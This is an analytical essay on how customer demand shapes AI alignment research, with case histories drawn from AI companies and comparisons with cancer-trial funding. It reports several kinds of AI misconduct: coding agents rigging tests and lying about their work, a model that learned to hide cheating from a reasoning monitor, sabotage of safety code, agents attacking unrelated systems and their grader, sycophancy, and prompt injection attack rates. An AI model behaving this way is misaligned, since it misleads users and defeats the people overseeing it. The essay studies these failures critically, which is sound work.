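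In early December 2026 the tracker was only a few days old, too new for sales figures to show whether buyers had responded to it. Comparing its scores with market shares could easily mislead. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates, and both companies sell a great deal to businesses, but their models are also among the most capable, and customers may have chosen them for that. Revenue from those customers could also have paid for the training that reduced cheating, in which case the sales came first. Model age could also produce a correlation, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5 and customers tend to move to newer models anyway. The 20 models come from far fewer companies, so even a strong correlation could mostly reflect the reputations of two or three of them.

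The launch offers a better test because it gave buyers new information without changing the models. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare models that scored worse than buyers had expected with similar models that Gray Swan hadn't tested. They would have to check that no rival cut its prices or released a new model in the same month, a condition that is hard to meet in AI.

### Failures that consumers and businesses notice

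Complaints give a rough idea of which failures users notice by themselves. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from websites that programmers use. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several.

| Type of failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
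| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 1.2% |
| Hidden backdoors | 0.4% |

Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how common each failure is. If overeagerness and test tampering each happened 1,000 times, but users noticed and reported 900 cases of overeagerness and only 50 of tampering, a developer that set its research priorities by counting complaints would work mainly on overeagerness.

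Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, most of the models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute did not admit afterwards to doing anything wrong. The institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

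Businesses are better placed than consumers to catch such failures. They can keep records of what an agent did, try several models on the same work and pay someone to check the results. They also have more reason to check, because a deleted database or a false entry in the accounts costs them money. A consumer who asks for advice about a quarrel has no record to check against and may never learn that the advice was bad. Flattering advice also pleases the consumer immediately, while the damage to a friendship comes later and falls partly on the friend.

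But an agent's mistakes don't always hurt the business that uses it, and they may not hurt the person who chose the model. If one team's agent deletes another team's file to save storage space, the first team looks efficient while the other has to repair the damage. Some businesses buy models to build companion apps or other consumer products. They earn more if users come back, so they may want the agreeable model their users prefer. Business demand therefore favours alignment most clearly where the buyer uses the agent for its own work and can trace what goes wrong.

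Neither users nor business customers can spot a model's hidden goal while its behavior looks normal. The 15 complaints about hidden backdoors could mean that backdoors are rare or that users rarely find them, and customers would keep buying the same models in either case.

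## Case histories from AI companies

A case history follows one decision closely enough to show how demand affected it and whether the customers or the research came first, which counts of papers rarely reveal. But a handful of cases can't show how common each pattern is. Journalists write about episodes that went very well or very badly, and outsiders seldom hear about safety projects that managers turned down. Companies also write much of the record themselves. A developer that reports a two-thirds fall in some kind of misbehaviour has chosen to publish that result, and usually chose the test as well.

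### Training that customers preferred

Training from human feedback began as safety research, before companies used it in products. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down exactly. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a skill with no commercial demand, by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

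By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, which continued text well but was poor at following instructions. Someone who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted.

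The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few examples of good answers to imitate. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run, which gives it clear commercial appeal.

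The new training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in recovered much of the loss, though not all of it. The new training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. ChatGPT, which used similar methods, followed in November. The research began years before it had customers, so demand can't explain why it started. Demand later spread the method through the industry and funded more work on it. Walsh found the same order of events in the chemical industry.

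Demand also influenced which kind of alignment OpenAI worked on. During training, the contractors had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, although OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation. On tasks that relied on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%). It was no less biased, and when deliberately asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 because it had become better at following instructions. Customers would see most of these changes as improvements, although the more toxic output could harm the people it targeted.

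Some safety researchers regret the episode because they think a method meant to make AI safer helped start a commercial race. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that human feedback mattered less to sales than people assumed. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so companies would have found a way to sell chatbots anyway. If Christiano is right, both the commercial benefit and the harm from this alignment research were real but modest.

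### Coding agents that rigged their tests

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on programmers' tests by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, and programmers soon complained about it publicly.

Three months later, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card that this kind of cheating had fallen by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with the older model. The new models were also much more likely to stop when the user told them not to cheat. Anthropic included a similar figure, 65%, in its launch announcement, which suggests that it expected the improvement to help sell the models.

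OpenAI reported similar progress that August. In one test of whether a model would lie about coding work, the rate of deception fell from 47% for the older o3 to 17% for GPT-5 with reasoning. In samples that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, deceptive answers of all kinds fell from 4.8% to 2.1%.

Customer demand probably sped up these fixes, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic knew about the cheating when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its researchers may have started work before anyone complained. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so a developer could report a large fall just by changing the mix. In June 2025 the evaluator METR found that o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see how its work would be scored, and in less than 1% on a broader set.

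A more serious worry is that commercial pressure might remove the signs of cheating without stopping it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether training can have this effect. One model monitored another's written reasoning during coding tasks and caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the other model's actions. The researchers then penalised the coding model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote about it, so a customer would have found it more trustworthy than before.

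The best argument for optimism about commercial demand comes from a later Anthropic study. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

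MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting stopped most of the wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad. Anthropic began to use the technique in its own training. Research on cheating, which annoyed paying programmers, had therefore also produced a way to reduce wider misbehaviour that those programmers would probably never have seen.

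Gray Swan's tests of the models on sale in late 2026 show that reward hacking persisted, and it no longer harms only the customer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident that year, named after OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

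### Prompt injection becomes a buyer's problem

For almost a decade, robustness to hostile inputs was an active academic field with few customers. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Thousands of papers followed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that much of this work addressed attacks that no real attacker would bother with, because simpler ones would work, such as knocking over a stop sign that a system is meant to recognise.

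Businesses were not asking for much help with protecting their machine-learning systems either. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), and 25 lacked the tools to do it. Most were still worrying about ordinary computer security.

That changed when companies began to sell assistants that read web pages and email and act for the user. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have leaked a business's data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

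Developers had started publishing measurements a few months earlier. OpenAI tested Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, before releasing it in January 2025. Anthropic did the same for its Chrome extension in August and for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

| Product | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 62% without protections | 23% |
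| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 23.6% without protections | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, November 2025 | 10.8% for an earlier model with older protections | 1.4% |

Each row shows that the developer could reduce the problem a lot once it tried. The rows come from different tests, so together they don't show that attacks became 40 times less likely to succeed over the year.

Low rates are also less reassuring here than for ordinary errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If one hostile message in 100 succeeds, someone who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate still left a meaningful risk, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

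In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities independently tested 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A company that bought a product because of the original figures would not have got the protection it paid for.

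In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that switches off or restricts features an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI aimed it at a small group of people with unusual security needs, such as executives, and offered it first to organisations. Spence's theory allows for a market split in this way, where cautious customers get a more robust product and everyone else keeps the convenience. By December 2026 buyers could also compare models' resistance to prompt injection on Gray Swan's public tests.

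Demand clearly changed what companies did about prompt injection, but only after developers had designed their agents to read instructions and untrusted material in the same stream of text. Security researchers had warned about this in 2022 and 2023, before most businesses had an agent to protect. If anyone had paid for robust designs then, the fixes might have been more fundamental than filters and extra training. But ten years of academic work without commercial pressure hadn't produced a reliable defence either, so late demand only partly explains the lack of one.

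### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version praised almost anything. Users posted examples of it applauding absurd business ideas and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

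Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had compared several versions of the update, and that users of the one it chose were more likely to come back every day. This is close to a real measure of demand, because people were deciding whether to use the product again, and it favoured the more flattering model. The controlled experiments on sycophancy found much the same preference.

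Yet the case is weak evidence that commercial demand deprives alignment research of resources. Sharma and colleagues had described sycophancy 18 months earlier, and OpenAI had its own researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI had not made this work part of its release process. Its remedies were mostly procedural. It added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, even when trials with users looked good.

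The correction was also commercial in a way, since public ridicule hurts a product. Flattery that each user enjoyed in private looked foolish once thousands of people compared examples, which supports the guess by Cheng and colleagues that people like flattery less when someone points it out. The correction came this quickly because the update was so extreme, and a model that became only a little more flattering each month would not produce screenshots for people to ridicule.

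The preference proved strong when OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to flatter less, and reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% in a test designed to provoke them. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users were distraught, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It then made GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

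When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to it, because only paying customers had the choice. But it suggests that a loud group of customers can influence a company far more than their number justifies, and that OpenAI could eventually disappoint them without serious harm to its business.

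### Computing power for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It called the problem superalignment, put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years. Such systems did not exist and no customer was asking for this work, so the promise was a good test of whether a successful AI company would pay for alignment research that had no market.

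By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. The refusals rule out the possibility that a new team simply couldn't find a use for so much. Kahn's sources also said that nobody had explained how the 20% would be calculated, or whether it would come all at once or in yearly instalments.

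Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, the team's share would have shrunk, because the 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would have received 20, or 5 a year when spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI were using 250 units a year by the end, the team's share would be 2%.

Demand may have been responsible. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and its users competed with researchers for chips, as customers do in Gan's model. But the team had also lost Sutskever's protection after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A research group whose leader has just tried to fire the chief executive may struggle to get resources at any company, whatever its customers want. The public record doesn't settle how much each cause mattered.

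Before the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. By breaking its promise, OpenAI lost one of the best-known researchers in the field to a competitor, so it was penalized in the market for staff rather than in sales.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei has made that kind of penalty part of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many recruits come to Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but sees a flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them, so its rivals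 may get a false impression of what attracts people.

The same essay, published on 30 November 2026, also announced a more expensive step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The start moved from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

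Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time in this industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

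The six-week and three-day figures differ because they describe different things. Amodei is talking about one company's next model, while Lifland's forecast concerns capabilities that depend on a longer run of research, most of which continues during the delay. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

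Anthropic has made a less conspicuous promise: as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies again to every new model.

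The transfer of staff is the most important part of the announcement for the direction of research. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Because these people came from capability work, the transfer changed the mix of research, not just the amount. But some of them will secure the model weights or filter misuse, and others will clean up the training tasks, which probably also improves the product. Amodei didn't say how many will study alignment problems that customers can't see.

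It is also unclear how much the delay conflicts with what customers want. They would have waited months for the model whether training began in November or January, so they lose nothing in December. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has separately paused launches of new models. Holding back a finished model that people would pay for sacrifices sales more clearly than delaying training does.

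### Why Anthropic might have waited

One commercial reason for Anthropic to wait is to protect its property, since a company that steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to develop it. In its prospectus, the document it gave investors before selling shares to the public that November, Anthropic said that it had put off a training run for more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the same delay. If so, investors first heard about it as a way to protect a valuable asset, and 11 days after the shares began trading it was described as partly a measure to improve alignment, though the two descriptions can both be true.

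Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. This criticism could do the company serious harm, because it recruits people by promising to be careful.

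Regulation gives Anthropic another motive. Most of Amodei's essay is a proposal for a federal law, which would carry less weight if the company had done nothing itself. Lotz notes that calls in Washington for new restrictions were growing. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. The leader might well like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. However, the law Amodei proposes would also bind Anthropic and let the government block its models.

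Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks refining those models anyway. Another thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic would have lost little of its lead by waiting. Outsiders can't check either suggestion without the company's original schedule.

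Conviction is the hardest motive to test. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always. The company's legal form makes such choices easier, because its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone and was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A month later it did slow down alone, though only slightly. Either the filing understated what Anthropic believed, or the criticism in between influenced the company.

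Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, but the rise does not establish demand for safety. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions greater trust in the company as one explanation, but also notes that bargain hunters were buying after the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Other technology shares rose too, including those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which gained 7.4%. If the prospectus described the same delay, investors already knew about much of it before they bought.

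The opposing commercial pressure is much easier to measure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading developers must earn a profit on that spending while keeping their customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. January will be a better test of Anthropic's motives than November was. If a rival has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own alignment work, it would lose customers by waiting longer.

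## What public research funding has corrected in other fields

A drug company loses sales for every month it spends on testing, as an AI company does when it delays a model. Economists have measured how this affects which research projects companies choose, and how far public funding offsets the effect. The best evidence comes from cancer research, where some treatments take many times longer to test than others.

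### Cancer trials that take too long

Before American regulators approve a cancer drug, its maker usually has to show that it helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients are expected to survive for many years. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial that followed patients with advanced disease for a median of 12.8 months. The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, paid for an 18-year trial that followed patients with early-stage disease for a median of 9.1 years.

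A long trial uses up the patent. American patents last 20 years, and drug companies file for them before they start testing on patients, because a rival might otherwise get there first. An 18-year trial therefore leaves about two years in which nobody else may sell the drug. If copies wipe out the profits as soon as the patent ends, the share of the drug's useful life that earns money for the company is

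1 − δ^(T − t)

Here T is the length of the patent and t is the time between filing and the first sale. δ is the value of each year relative to the one before, and it is below 1 because of interest and the chance that a better drug appears. With δ = 0.95 and T = 20, the company profits from 58% of the useful life of a drug that takes three years to test, but only 10% of one that takes 18. If impatient managers discount each year by another 5%, the shares fall to 36% and 4%.

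This problem differs from hidden quality because everybody can see the value of a drug that prevents cancer, and plenty of people would pay for it, but the proof that it works arrives too late for the company to profit. Alignment research on failures that emerge only after years of use could suffer in the same way, even if customers understood AI perfectly. Patents matter much less in AI, so the similarity lies mainly in companies' impatience for returns.

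Budish and colleagues took cancer trials from a federal register covering 1973 to 2011 and matched them to survival records for 201 groups of patients, each with one type of cancer, usually at one stage. Trials were most common where patients had the least time to live:

| Purpose of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treating cancer that has come back | Few (no exact figure) | 17,679 |
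| Treating cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treating cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Treating cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Preventing cancer | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, each extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, or about 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients.

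That pattern alone doesn't show that companies choose badly, because early-stage cancers might offer fewer scientific leads, and a government that cared only about patients would also prefer research that helps them sooner. Budish and colleagues used two comparisons to address these objections.

### Blood counts in place of survival

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measure that regulators accept in place of survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, they accept measures such as blood cell counts, which can show that a treatment is working long before survival data are available. In the approvals that Budish and colleagues could check, 92% of drugs for these blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% of drugs for other cancers.

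Trials of blood cancers did not become rarer as survival improved, as we would expect if poor science or weak demand explained the shortage of research on patients who live longer. Blood cancers also had about 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival. The two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials where patients died quickly and a surrogate endpoint would have saved little time, which makes it less likely that blood cancers attract more research simply because they are easier to study.

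A bad surrogate could do harm. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, tend to be higher in men with more advanced prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't drive the disease. A drug that lowered PSA might not help anyone live longer, and companies would still have a reason to develop it if regulators accepted lower PSA as proof that the drug worked.

Public funding has helped identify good surrogates. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials supported the finding, and regulators began to accept both measures as surrogates. Companies then used them to win approval for almost all of the main heart drugs, including statins. No single company had much reason to pay for a study like Framingham, because its rivals could have used the results too.

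The AI equivalent of a surrogate endpoint in medicine would be a quick test that predicted how a model would behave over years of use. Developers could use it as a target, and customers could use it to compare models, as hospitals compared scanners by radiation dose. Such a test may be harder to find than a medical surrogate because some models can detect when they are being tested.

### What public trials made up for

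The second comparison is between private and public trials. For each extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones, so the private decline was about 50% steeper. (Budish and colleagues put the difference at 35% because they express the extra decline as a share of the total private decline.) Public money also paid for all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, except six whose dates look like typing errors.

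Public funders may care more than companies about distant results, or they may deliberately fill gaps that companies leave. Either way, companies neglect slow research. But public trials were also rarer where patients survived longer, so public money reduced the imbalance without removing it. Some of the remaining imbalance may be justified, since patients also benefit from quick results. The register lacks a sponsor for about half the trials, which would distort the comparison if the missing sponsors were mostly companies running long trials.

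Prevention is the extreme case. Budish and colleagues found only six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer. Four relied on surrogates, such as the cervical cancer vaccines, which won approval by preventing infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied on publicly funded trials. One was tamoxifen, already used as a treatment, which regulators approved in 1998 to prevent breast cancer in high-risk women. No company had brought a prevention drug to market by running its own long trial to show that the drug reduced cancer cases.

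Budish and colleagues estimated the harm from the delays by supposing that survival from other cancers had improved since 1973 the way survival from blood cancers had. For patients diagnosed in the United States in 2003, five-year survival would then have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. They would have gained about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years in total. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss for that one group of patients is $89 billion.

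The evidence that companies avoid slow research is much stronger than the estimate of what this costs. The 95% range for that loss is $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure also includes gains that don't come from correcting companies' impatience, because quicker trials would help patients even if companies chose their research perfectly. And it assumes that every other cancer has a surrogate as good as a blood count that could be found.

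### Whether companies cut back when governments pay

Public money does little good if companies respond by dropping the same work. It is hard to tell whether they do, because governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, and companies invest in those fields too.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) got around this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using the way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Reviewers score each application, and each institute funds the best ones until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are similar in quality, so it is largely luck whether a field gets more than its share of these borderline grants. If ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the cut-off, about five would normally succeed. If seven do, the field gets two extra grants, worth about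 $3.2 million at the average size.

Azoulay and colleagues then counted later company patents in related areas, whether or not those patents cited NIH research. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents. The count would not have risen if companies had simply abandoned the work that NIH took over. The estimate is only weakly significant, with a 95% range from about zero to just over five. A less strict method, which compares all changes in funding within each field, gives 3.2 with much less uncertainty.

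About half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. This is good for medicine, but it could be a drawback in AI, where a grant to study what happens inside a model might also help a company make its next model more capable.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) measured companies' own research spending instead of their patents. It used changes in government funding for defence research, such as the sharp increases in many rich countries after 2001, because governments usually make these changes for military reasons and not because an industry has become more promising. When government funding for research in an industry or company rose by 10%, private research spending there rose by 5% to 6%, the opposite of crowding out. This held both for industries in several countries and for French companies. ITIF (2019), an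 American think tank on technology policy, gives 4.3% in its summary of the study.

At these percentages, in an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million from the government would bring in $20 million to $24 million from companies. But Moretti and colleagues measured only the amount of private research, and the extra spending could go to whatever the companies already preferred. If a government paid AI companies to study robustness, they might also hire more people to work on speed.

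### Paying scientists to change topic

Changing what researchers work on is expensive. NIH sometimes invites applications on topics it wants studied more, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation*, the study covered 2002 to 2009, and Myers compared the wording of each invitation with scientists' earlier abstracts to measure how close their work already was to the topic.

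According to an abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a shift of that size qualitatively small. It might mean studying a related virus with familiar methods. Money mattered much less than familiarity with the topic. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether someone applied as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

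Targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists. But most applicants will be scientists whose work already resembles the topic, and some may change little except the description of their project. Training students could be a cheaper way to build up a neglected field, since they have less existing work to abandon, though Myers did not estimate that.

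The terms of a grant matter as well as its topic. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of academics how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not researchers without permanent jobs. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham conclude that scientists often race to win funding, which suggests that secure funding could slow the racing down. These are survey answers, and researchers with real grants might behave differently.

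### Narrow and open requests

A government also has to decide how precisely to describe the research it wants. From 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In conventional competitions, it specified the technology. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might use.

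*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost in the same competition. An open award made a company more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win later defence contracts outside the programme. A conventional award had no positive effect on new technology, but tied companies more closely to the programme. Open competitions attracted less established companies, which might have explained the difference, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that openness itself also mattered.

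The open competitions cost about $1 billion over three years. SBTC (2022), which represents small technology companies, complained that the study did not compare the open competitions with the successful traditional programme. This seems inconsistent with the study's design, which covers both kinds of competition, although comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can't show what either programme achieved as a whole. GAO, which audits for Congress, was more positive, crediting the Air Force with "success in some areas" in the title of *Small Business Research Programs* (2022).

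This study counts venture capital and patents as success, so it doesn't show that governments should leave safety research entirely open. A company that can propose anything will tend to propose something it could also sell, and few would volunteer to look for goals in AI systems that tests fail to reveal. A government could avoid both problems by naming the failure it wants to prevent and letting companies choose the method.

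### A helicopter that attackers could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did roughly this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The programme aimed to build vehicles whose software attackers could not hijack, using *formal verification*. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then construct a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code does it. The proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only those somebody tries.

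HACMS built on earlier public research. In 2009 NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, verified a *kernel* called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. Verifying seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. HACMS teams used seL4 and other verified software to rebuild the systems of a small drone and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

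Hired attackers tried to break into the helicopter's computer. Before the rebuild, they could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily, Kevin Hartnett reported in *Quanta*'s *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). After it, they had six weeks and more access than a real enemy would get, including full control of one part of the onboard computer, but they could not break out of that part or disturb the flight.

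This is unusually good evidence for a safety programme, because the same helicopter can be compared before and after. But the evidence comes from only a few vehicles and one group of attackers. A proof also covers only the properties engineers wrote down and assumes the hardware works as described.

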